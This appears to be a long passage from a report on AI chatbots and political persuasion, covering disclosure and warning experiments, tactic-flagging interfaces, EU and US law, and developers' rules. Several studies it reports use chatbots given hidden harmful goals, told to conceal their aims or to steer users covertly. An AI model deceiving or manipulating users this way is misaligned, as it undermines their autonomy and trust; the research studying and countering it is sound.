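People may still want to know that a machine is contacting them, even if knowing doesn't help them resist it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, studied such attitudes in February and March 2026 with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Participants named an issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to talk with them about it. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign was described as using a human or a chatbot, and whether it was described as trying to inform or to persuade.

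Because they crossed the two features, they could estimate a separate penalty for each. The table gives the differences on seven-point scales, with the American figure first and the British second.

| Rating of the outreach | Persuading instead of informing | Chatbot instead of human |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to one's freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
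| Positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 |

In the last row, only the British figure for persuasion is statistically significant. Willingness was already low, probably because few people want to discuss an issue they care about with the other side.

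People disliked the attempt to persuade them and the use of a machine about equally, but apparently for different reasons. They saw the attempt to persuade them as a threat to their freedom, and the use of a machine as much less of one. They objected to the machine more because they thought campaigns shouldn't behave this way. This distinction is close to philosophers' accounts of manipulation, which mostly focus on what an influencer is trying to do and how.

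Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted that the penalty for using AI to persuade would exceed the sum of the separate penalties for AI and persuasion. It didn't in either country, and in Britain it was smaller than the sum. Using AI therefore tends to reduce goodwill most where it seems most defensible. A civic group that uses a chatbot only to explain a ballot measure, for example, starts with more goodwill, so it has more to lose.

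Respondents were reacting to a paragraph about an opponent's campaign, and they might be more forgiving of their own side or of a chatbot they had used. Disapproval also offers little protection against persuasion. Most people in the chatbot experiment knew they were talking to an AI, and it still shifted their views.

### Knowing the chatbot's aim

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who read the chatbot's aim argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign, although they were no angrier than the others. They kept engaging with the chatbot, writing slightly more messages than people who had seen no disclosure.

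The card participants read quoted the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and its instruction to conceal its goal, so the experiment can't show which detail made the difference. The card also depended on an honest operator, because a party that wants to hide its chatbot's purpose won't disclose it.

A school or an election office could give a general warning without such cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested one on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group read both this general warning and a specific one about which answer the chatbot would push them towards.

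In the first experiment, on housing policy, the general warning reduced the change in people's views by 1.8 points out of 100. In the second, which covered 15 political questions, the general warning reduced it by 3.2 points and the version with the specific warning by 3.5. The second experiment had wide margins of error, and the general warning's effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

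Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, or by 46% counting only the general warning. When they combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced persuasion by 2.1 points, a quarter of the 8.4-point average change in views among the unwarned groups. The size of the estimate depends on how the experiments are weighted, but both calculations show that the warnings helped.

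Naming the chatbot's side added surprisingly little. Perhaps anyone can tell which side a chatbot is on from its first reply, but people don't consider that somebody may have set it up to take that side. If so, a warning that names the side would be more useful against a chatbot that slips in an occasional argument, because its side is harder to see.

The result also seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, in which a warning made no detectable difference to conversations about conspiracy theories. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. Housing policy has decent arguments on both sides, so a warned person has good reason to wonder what the chatbot left out. The evidence against a conspiracy theory may be strong enough to convince even someone who is wary. This explanation would be reassuring, but neither project compared the two kinds of topic.

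### Accusations of political bias

A warning can also make people less receptive to true claims. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT had instructions to argue for the economists' view and not to deceive anyone.

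Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. In the strongest version, they also read about political donations by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a genuine photograph of him with a politician from that party (Nancy Pelosi for Republicans, Donald Trump for Democrats).

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. Among people who had held the belief strongly, that warning cut the share who gave it up completely from 34% to 22%. The milder party warning made the fall in agreement 23% smaller, and both warnings had significantly more effect than a neutral notice that AI systems can be biased.

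Warned participants wrote more and argued more. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, extra arguing seemed to show that people had regained some control. In this study, people were defending a mistake, and they were reacting to a fact about the company's chief executive that had no bearing on whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Arguing back is therefore poor evidence of better reasoning.

People are less persuaded by chatbots they see as biased, and politicians can encourage that perception whenever it suits them. A candidate whose false claims chatbots keep correcting has an obvious motive to call the chatbots biased. However, even the strongest attack left almost three-quarters of the correction's effect intact.

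### Flagging tactics during the conversation

People may forget a warning by the time they need it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) built an interface that marks manipulative passages as they appear. In their study, 488 people sought everyday advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, half the participants saw a notice that it might be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags under its replies naming the kind of pressure it was using, and could click to see the exact phrase and the hidden motive it might serve.

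People without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, and people with it moved 3.3, a reduction of 78%. That is the largest effect in any of these trials, but the interface combined a warning, an explanation of tactics and a disclosure of motives. The disclosure of motives may account for much of the reduction.

The interface also relied on information that no voter would have, because it took its tags from the plan in which the chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply. The researchers had first tried to detect tactics from the text alone, but gave up. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two of the researchers agreed with each other at 0.35 to 0.49, and an AI classifier agreed with them at 0.01 to 0.11.

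Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, used a working classifier to look for five patterns, such as flattery and favouring particular brands. Their 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that steered some of their choices. Live warnings reduced the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Warnings given in advance had no significant effect, and neither did live warnings that made people write a response before continuing.

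These comparisons are rough because each group had about 30 people. Oddly, people who got the live warnings were no better at pointing out manipulation, and 80% of all participants never flagged any. A brief interruption may have been enough to make the warned group reconsider the recommendation without working out what was wrong with it.

### Being able to check the claims

Warnings rarely lead people to check anything. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from participants who had seen the tags, and only 1.1% asked for sources or proof. About 40% contained no resistance.

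Effort is a likely reason. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies in which explanations made people less likely to follow an AI's mistakes only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem alone. They also cite a trial in which live monitoring helped people tell true statements from false ones without adding to their mental effort, but could turn them away from accurate content when the monitor was wrong.

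There is fairly good evidence that knowing a chatbot has or might have an aim helps people, and that knowing only that it is an AI does not. There is much less evidence on checking a chatbot's claims. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on official chatbots, notes that research has not yet established whether people scrutinise such chatbots less than other sources. This gap is serious because a person who knows only the chatbot's aim has as much reason to doubt its true claims as its false ones.

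### Whether warnings breed general distrust

If warnings simply make people believe less of everything, voters might end up rejecting a chatbot's correct polling times along with its propaganda. The trials give mixed evidence on this objection:

- Orchinik and Rand's warnings lowered trust in generative AI by 0.8 points out of 100, which could be chance.
- DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning lowered trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 SD.
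- In Smith and colleagues' trial, general trust in AI fell whether or not people had seen the tags. Everyone learned at the end that the chatbot had manipulated them, which may have done the damage.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) offers weak evidence that people can learn to discriminate between requests for money. In the study, 141 people played a game in which they acted as a language model in training, while 133 others watched a video on the history of AI. The game lowered by 42% the odds that a chatbot would later persuade them. Among the people the chatbot did persuade, players gave more than video watchers to a charity ($72 against $63) and less to a chatbot asking for money without any cause ($43 against $61). But these amounts come from small groups of people who had already decided to pay, and fewer players than video watchers gave to the charity at all.

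Questions about trust can't settle the matter, because people's ratings of an AI and their beliefs can change separately. In *Sensed but Not Told*, people rated a chatbot as less persuasive after learning that it had secretly adapted to them, but their attitudes shifted no less than before. The disclosure always came halfway through, so boredom could explain the lower ratings. Someone might also report the same trust in AI as ever and still dismiss every accurate claim in a conversation they had been warned about. Orchinik and Rand didn't test for that, but list it as a question for future work.

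A trial could test it by randomly assigning people to a warning or no warning, and to a chatbot that argues from accurate claims or one that argues from misleading ones. Suppose it compared two warnings and produced these invented results, in points of opinion change:

| | Accurate chatbot | Misleading chatbot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Warning A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Warning B | 9 | 3 | 6 |

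Judged by average persuasion, as in most of these trials, warning A looks better because it cuts the effect by 50%, compared with 40% for warning B. But warning A has only made people harder to move. The number that answers the objection is a difference:

gain in discernment = fall with the misleading chatbot − fall with the accurate chatbot

warning A: 5 − 5 = 0

warning B: 7 − 1 = 6

The misleading chatbot should sometimes mislead by leaving facts out, as well as by inventing them. The researchers should also record separately whether people doubted a claim, checked it and acted on it, as *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* recommends. A few weeks later, they could have the same people ask an ordinary chatbot for their voter registration deadline and see whether they believe the correct answer.

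## Laws, court rulings and company rules

Laws and company rules can put duties on the people who build or run AI systems, whereas warnings leave voters to defend themselves. The European Union (EU) has gone furthest by banning manipulation, which it justifies partly on the grounds of human autonomy. American rules mostly deal with particular acts, such as using cloned voices in phone calls, and a federal judge has struck down two California laws. Beyond these laws, much depends on what developers promise about their own models.

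### The European ban, condition by condition

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and two bans in its Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative and deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. Authorities can fine a company that breaks either ban up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

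The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain how authorities should read these bans, though they don't bind the courts. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions all hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
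3. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose Ruth's city is in the EU, and she votes for the challenger after the campaign sends her the frightening picture.

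The campaign meets the first condition because it used an AI system. A lone supporter who made the picture at home might be exempt as a private user, but a volunteer acting for the campaign would not be.

The second is probably met too. Ruth can see the picture, so it isn't subliminal, but the Commission counts a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed or objectively aims to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. One of its examples is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data. The Commission also accepts that a system can manipulate without any human intending it, so the campaign couldn't excuse itself by saying that the model had found Ruth's fear on its own. The ban extends to techniques that people notice but can't resist, so a chatbot that used guilt as openly as Janice's father did could qualify, although Susser and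 colleagues wouldn't call that manipulation.

It is harder to say whether the message distorted Ruth's decision, and a case could go either way. The Commission looks for a substantial impact, more than a "minor influence". An authority has to prove only that the picture was likely to impair the judgement of an average person in the targeted group, or of Ruth herself if the message was highly personalised. It doesn't have to prove that the picture changed her vote. Even accurate information can count if its presentation misleads, as the EU's highest court has held in consumer cases. The campaign would point out that Ruth still knew who both candidates were, and that AI conversations usually move opinions of famous politicians by only a few points out of 100. The authority could answer that an average is weak evidence about a woman whom the software picked out for her fear.

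The message almost certainly fails the fourth condition. The Commission is mainly concerned with physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, and voting for the wrong mayor is none of these. The picture might upset Ruth for a night, but short-lived and reversible effects usually fall below the threshold.

The cloned voice that gave Ruth a false election date doesn't meet the harm requirement either, because a lost vote isn't one of the listed harms. That is much stranger in this case, since the voice is plainly deceptive and Ruth can't make an informed decision without knowing which day she can vote.

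A lawyer could still argue that 10,000 such calls might count as harm to a group of people, because the Commission allows that individual harms may combine with broader harms to society and tells authorities to consider systemic and indirect effects. But the Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* criticises the guidelines for having no concrete examples related to elections. The guidelines do mention elections in passing, as a sensitive context in which a developer has less excuse for a chatbot's accidental falsehoods.

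Article 5(1)(b) doesn't cover Ruth's case. Her fear of burglars has nothing to do with her age, a disability or her economic position, and the Commission excludes states that anyone might experience, such as loneliness or a grievance. Elena, whose employer cut her hours, has a stronger case, since temporary unemployment and heavy debt may count. This ban is easier to apply in one respect, because nobody has to show that the technique impaired an informed decision, but it still requires significant harm. A campaign that sent false voting dates to confused elderly voters would probably fall outside both bans, though national election law might prohibit it.

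The Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, in which a system explains its objectives, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to evaluate it. Daniel's chatbot doesn't fit that description, because it hides its aim and gets three claims in ten wrong. But that alone doesn't make it illegal under Article 5, whose other conditions must also be met. The Act therefore doesn't forbid a good deal of influence that falls short of the Commission's description of lawful persuasion.

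Article 5 covers process harm only when outcome harm is at least likely. European consumer law has no such threshold. It bans misleading commercial practices that are likely to affect a purchase, so in this respect shoppers are better protected from misleading sellers than voters are from misleading campaigns.

### A small push on many voters

Suppose a company slants its chatbot so slightly that each user becomes only 0.2 percentage points more likely to vote for one candidate, and 5 million users vote:

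effect on one voter = 0.2% = 1 in 500

effect on the election = 5,000,000 × 1/500 = 10,000 votes

Ten thousand votes can decide a close national election. But the third and fourth conditions depend mainly on the first line, and a change of 1 in 500 is a good example of a minor influence. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant to whether harm is significant, but adds that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". On that reading, a harm too small to be significant for one voter is still not significant when 5 million voters suffer it.

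*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, notes that low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to society. The researchers deliberately measured effects below the Act's threshold, partly because causing significant harm in an experiment would be unethical. This creates a problem for enforcement, since the best experimental evidence on manipulation will nearly always concern harms that the ban does not cover.

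There is still a good reason for the threshold. Without it, authorities that can impose very large fines would have to decide which political messages were too persuasive, and much ordinary campaigning would be at risk.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, comes closer to dealing with the problem of scale. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it agree to assess and reduce four systemic risks, including "harmful manipulation". The code defines this as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Because the definition covers large populations, the 10,000 votes would matter. DeepMind's researchers describe both the Act and the code as defining manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes, but that description fits Article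 5 better than the code, which also covers a model's capacity to manipulate.

The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Developers send their full risk reports to the Commission's AI Office, so voters don't normally see them. The code covers what a model could do and sets no rules for what a campaign may send to Ruth.

### Systems built to influence votes

The AI Act also has a class of high-risk systems, which companies may sell only after assessing and managing the risks. This class includes systems intended to influence an election or how people vote. The European Commission's *Recital 62* bases this classification on the risk of "undue external interference with the right to vote" and of damage to democracy.

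The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* analyses the Commission's draft guidelines on this class. Under the draft, a system belongs to the class if someone intends it to affect voters' choices or turnout, and nobody has to show that it works. This avoids the difficulty with small effects. The class includes campaign chatbots that promote a candidate, software that targets political advertisements, and voting aids that match people with parties, whether a party, an agency or an advocacy group runs them.

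The high-risk class excludes tools that voters don't deal with directly, including ones that generate campaign material. Software that chose Ruth's picture and sent it to her would probably be high-risk, but it might not be if it only suggested the picture to a staff member who then sent it, even though Ruth would receive the same message.

General chatbots are also excluded if they have "sufficient safeguards", such as clearly refusing to give voting advice. It is unclear whether the "leaky refusals" that journalists found before the midterms would meet this standard. The European Partnership for Democracy wants the final guidelines to state which safeguards would be enough.

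None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 amendment that simplified the AI Act, sets 2 December 2027 as the starting date for this class. Until then, a campaign can run a persuasive chatbot in the EU without that risk assessment.

The EU regulation on political advertising is the rule that would help Ruth most. Since October 2025, anyone who targets political advertisements online may use only personal data that they collected from the person concerned, with that person's explicit consent. The challenger's campaign learned of Ruth's fear from a neighbourhood forum and never asked for her consent. If its message counts as an online political advertisement, the targeting is illegal, and nobody has to show that the picture distorted her judgement or harmed her.

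The European Commission explains that the regulation also bans profiling based on especially sensitive data, including political opinions, and targeting people who are at least a year below voting age. Political advertisements must carry a disclosure that includes information about any use of AI to target them. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU rather than comply, so small parties lost a cheap way to reach voters who had never heard of them. The regulation also barely addresses voters who ask a general chatbot for advice.

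### What Europeans must be told

Article 50 of the AI Act contains the disclosure duties. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties took effect. The July amendment briefly delayed one of these duties for older generative systems.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
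|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | The developer | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-made content so that software can detect it | The developer | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Label deepfakes | Whoever uses the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Whoever uses the system | 2 August 2026 |

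The last duty doesn't apply if someone has reviewed the text properly and taken editorial responsibility for it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's summary, *EU AI Act Update*, explains that a cursory check isn't enough. Breaking these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Article 50 mostly requires the kind of label that made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial. Disclosing a chatbot's aim is more useful, and Article 50 comes closest to requiring this for AI agents that act on their own, which must disclose whom they are acting for. An agent that texts voters for a candidate would have to name that candidate's campaign, and most voters could infer its aim from that. A general chatbot with a hidden instruction to favour the same candidate would only have to disclose that it was an AI.

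The rule on deepfakes is better suited to its problem. The label must be clear, and people must be able to see or hear it without special tools when they first encounter the content. The tiny "AI-generated" label in the corner of the Republican video of James Talarico would probably break the rule in Europe. Satire and art face a lighter requirement, so the picture of a yoga teacher twisted into a pretzel would need only a discreet notice. But if a video mixes satire with information, the Commission treats it as information.

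A labelling requirement does not stop people who ignore the law. Whoever made the false Irish news bulletin wanted viewers to believe it, so they were unlikely to label it. The machine-readable marking is more promising in such cases, because the developer adds it automatically and a platform could check for it. However, a forger can still use an open model and remove the marking.

### The American ruling on cloned voices

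The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set the country's clearest national rule on AI voices 18 days after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, when it ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. The law generally requires callers to get a person's consent before using an artificial or recorded voice, but it is more lenient about political calls to landlines.

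The ruling requires consent whether or not the message is true. An honest reminder to vote, in a cloned voice that the candidate approved, can be illegal if it goes to mobile phones without the recipients' consent. This makes the rule easy to enforce and hard to attack as political censorship, but it doesn't cover online videos or chatbots. Even Steve Kramer's fine was based on the false caller ID, not the cloned voice. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, federal trial judges have been free to disagree with the FCC's reading of the 1991 law.

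### State deepfake laws in court

More than half of American states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections. Some laws require a label, and others ban deceptive fakes for a period before the vote. The important court cases concern the laws in California and Minnesota.

California passed two laws in September 2024. One banned maliciously distributing materially deceptive AI content about candidates and elections, mainly in the 120 days before a vote, and allowed parody only with a label. The other required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, sued over the laws. He had used an AI voice to make Kamala Harris appear to mock herself in a parody of a campaign ad, and Governor Gavin Newsom had publicly said that such a video should be illegal.

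In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, suspended most of the first law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The label it required would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. Mendez thought that the usual remedy for false political speech was more speech, and that candidates could already sue for defamation. In August 2025 he struck down both laws, the first because it violated freedom of speech and the second because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

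Minnesota's law makes it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake of someone without their consent within a set period before an election, if the intent is to hurt a candidate or influence the result. It has no explicit exception for parody or for labelled fakes. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, challenged this law too. In January 2025 a judge declined to suspend it, because Kohls's videos were clearly parodies that the law didn't cover and Franson had waited too long to sue. The judge also threw out an expert's statement defending the law because it cited articles that ChatGPT had invented. The decision didn't settle whether the law is constitutional, and the social network X brought its own challenge in April 2025.

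Two older Supreme Court decisions help explain these cases. In 2012 the court struck down a law against lying about military medals and held that false statements don't lose constitutional protection merely because they are false. In a 2018 case about clothing at polling stations, it remarked that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

A state therefore has a much stronger legal case for banning a call that gives Ruth the wrong election day than for banning a fake video about the mayor's record. This distinction is close to the one between agency and authenticity. Officials can look up the date of an election, and nobody has a political interest in keeping it open to debate. But people are supposed to argue during an election about how to judge a candidate's record. Minnesota's strongest reply is that a fabricated recording is more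 like the false date than an opinion, because whether somebody said certain words is also a matter of fact.

### Protecting voters from deception and from the state

Mendez's preference for more speech has a weakness because replies take time. The Slovak recording spread while a silence law limited any reply. An American candidate faces no such law but may still need a day to prove that a recording is fake, and some voters will never see the correction.

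The objection to bans is that whoever enforces them may have an interest in the result. Newsom, for example, was a political ally of the woman Kohls had mocked. A government can use a law against deceiving voters to punish its critics, and even under an honest government, such a law may scare people out of making legitimate jokes.

Lahmann, Custers and Scott (2025) raise another objection to state intervention in *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*. When officials remove or correct manipulative content, they interfere with citizens, "without consulting them", to improve their beliefs. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism. A government that does this in the name of autonomy treats voters as unable to judge for themselves, although the principle of autonomy assumes that they can.

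Lahmann and colleagues write mainly about state systems that would use AI to detect and counter hostile influence campaigns. Such systems would need data about innocent people as well as hostile ones, and would sometimes accuse the wrong person. Platforms also moderate content, but their users have at least agreed to a contract, while citizens have no such contract with the state. Lahmann and colleagues find the evidence of harm inconclusive, but accept that a government might still act as a precaution if it has a legal basis and keeps its measures strictly proportionate to the risk.

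This is a strong case against letting a ministry delete political posts, but a much weaker one against some of the other rules. Ruth had already decided to vote, so a ban on false election dates helps her do what she wants without replacing her judgement. A duty to disclose who is behind a chatbot gives her more information without removing any arguments. The consent rule for political targeting is hardly paternalistic either, since she can agree to be targeted.

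The charge is strongest against a ban on persuading people too well. If Daniel hears 15 true arguments for rent control from an openly partisan chatbot and changes his mind, an official who steps in to protect him has taken a side in the debate. The AI Act's threshold of significant harm makes such an intervention less likely. That is a better defence of the threshold than any argument about the size of the fines.

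### What developers promise

Company rules can go further than laws, because a company doesn't violate the American Constitution by deciding what its own model writes. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, although most risk management remains voluntary.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should behave, and its treatment of manipulation is close to the philosophers' accounts. Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution includes a test: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test resembles Susser and colleagues' idea of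 hidden influence and Christman's question of whether people would accept a change if they knew how it came about. Operators can restrict or adjust what Claude does, but they aren't supposed to be able to turn it against its users' basic interests.

In September 2025 Anthropic loosened its rules for customers in one way, replacing a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with a narrower one on uses that deceive voters, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. A campaign may now use Claude to draft a speech, but not to choose which voters to target with frightening messages. Under Anthropic's policy for the 2026 midterms, Claude was supposed to give up-to-date information. Outsiders can test whether it does, and the results of the June audit of voting rules were disappointing.

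OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for ChatGPT, bars models from steering users in pursuit of their own agenda. Its examples of steering include leaving out relevant facts and emphasising some viewpoints over others, so the rule covers accurate but one-sided answers that would pass a fact-check. The Spec allows general political persuasion but prohibits content that manipulates a particular person or group by exploiting their characteristics. The message to Ruth would break this rule even where no law prohibits it.

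OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, originally tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The most serious rating was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o as a medium risk for persuasion. In April 2025 it removed the category and said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

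OpenAI's removal of the persuasion category is easier to defend than it first appears. OpenAI reserved the new framework for severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and nothing in the experiments suggests that a chatbot can convince almost anyone of anything. But the definition, like Article 5, misses a slant that changes 10,000 votes, because it causes no deaths and no obvious financial damage. Without the category, OpenAI also no longer promises to measure a new model's persuasiveness before releasing it.

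In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold that triggers extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, the model in its manipulation experiments, hadn't reached the threshold. Google gives no numbers for "substantially" or "severe", so readers can't tell from the published results how much further a model would have to go to reach it.

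These promises differ a great deal in how far outsiders can check them:

| Promise | What outsiders can check | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude doesn't manipulate users | How Claude answers test questions, including under instructions that auditors write themselves | The instructions that real operators give it |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: limits on campaign use | Cases that the companies choose to disclose | How many campaigns break the rules without consequences |
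| OpenAI: no agenda and no selective omission | Whether matching questions about rival candidates get equally full answers | Whether a slant came from a deliberate choice in post-training |
| Google DeepMind: extra precautions above a threshold | The test itself, because the researchers published their protocols and materials | How the company decides whether a result is severe enough |

The promises about a model's behaviour are the easiest to test, and researchers have already done some of the testing. In the British experiments, GPT-4o argued for positions while following instructions to conceal its aim. Such a test can show what a model will do when asked, but not how often people ask. To learn that, outsiders need the companies' records, but they get only the figures that the companies select. One such figure is Anthropic's count of how often people ask Claude how to vote, which nobody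 outside the company can repeat.
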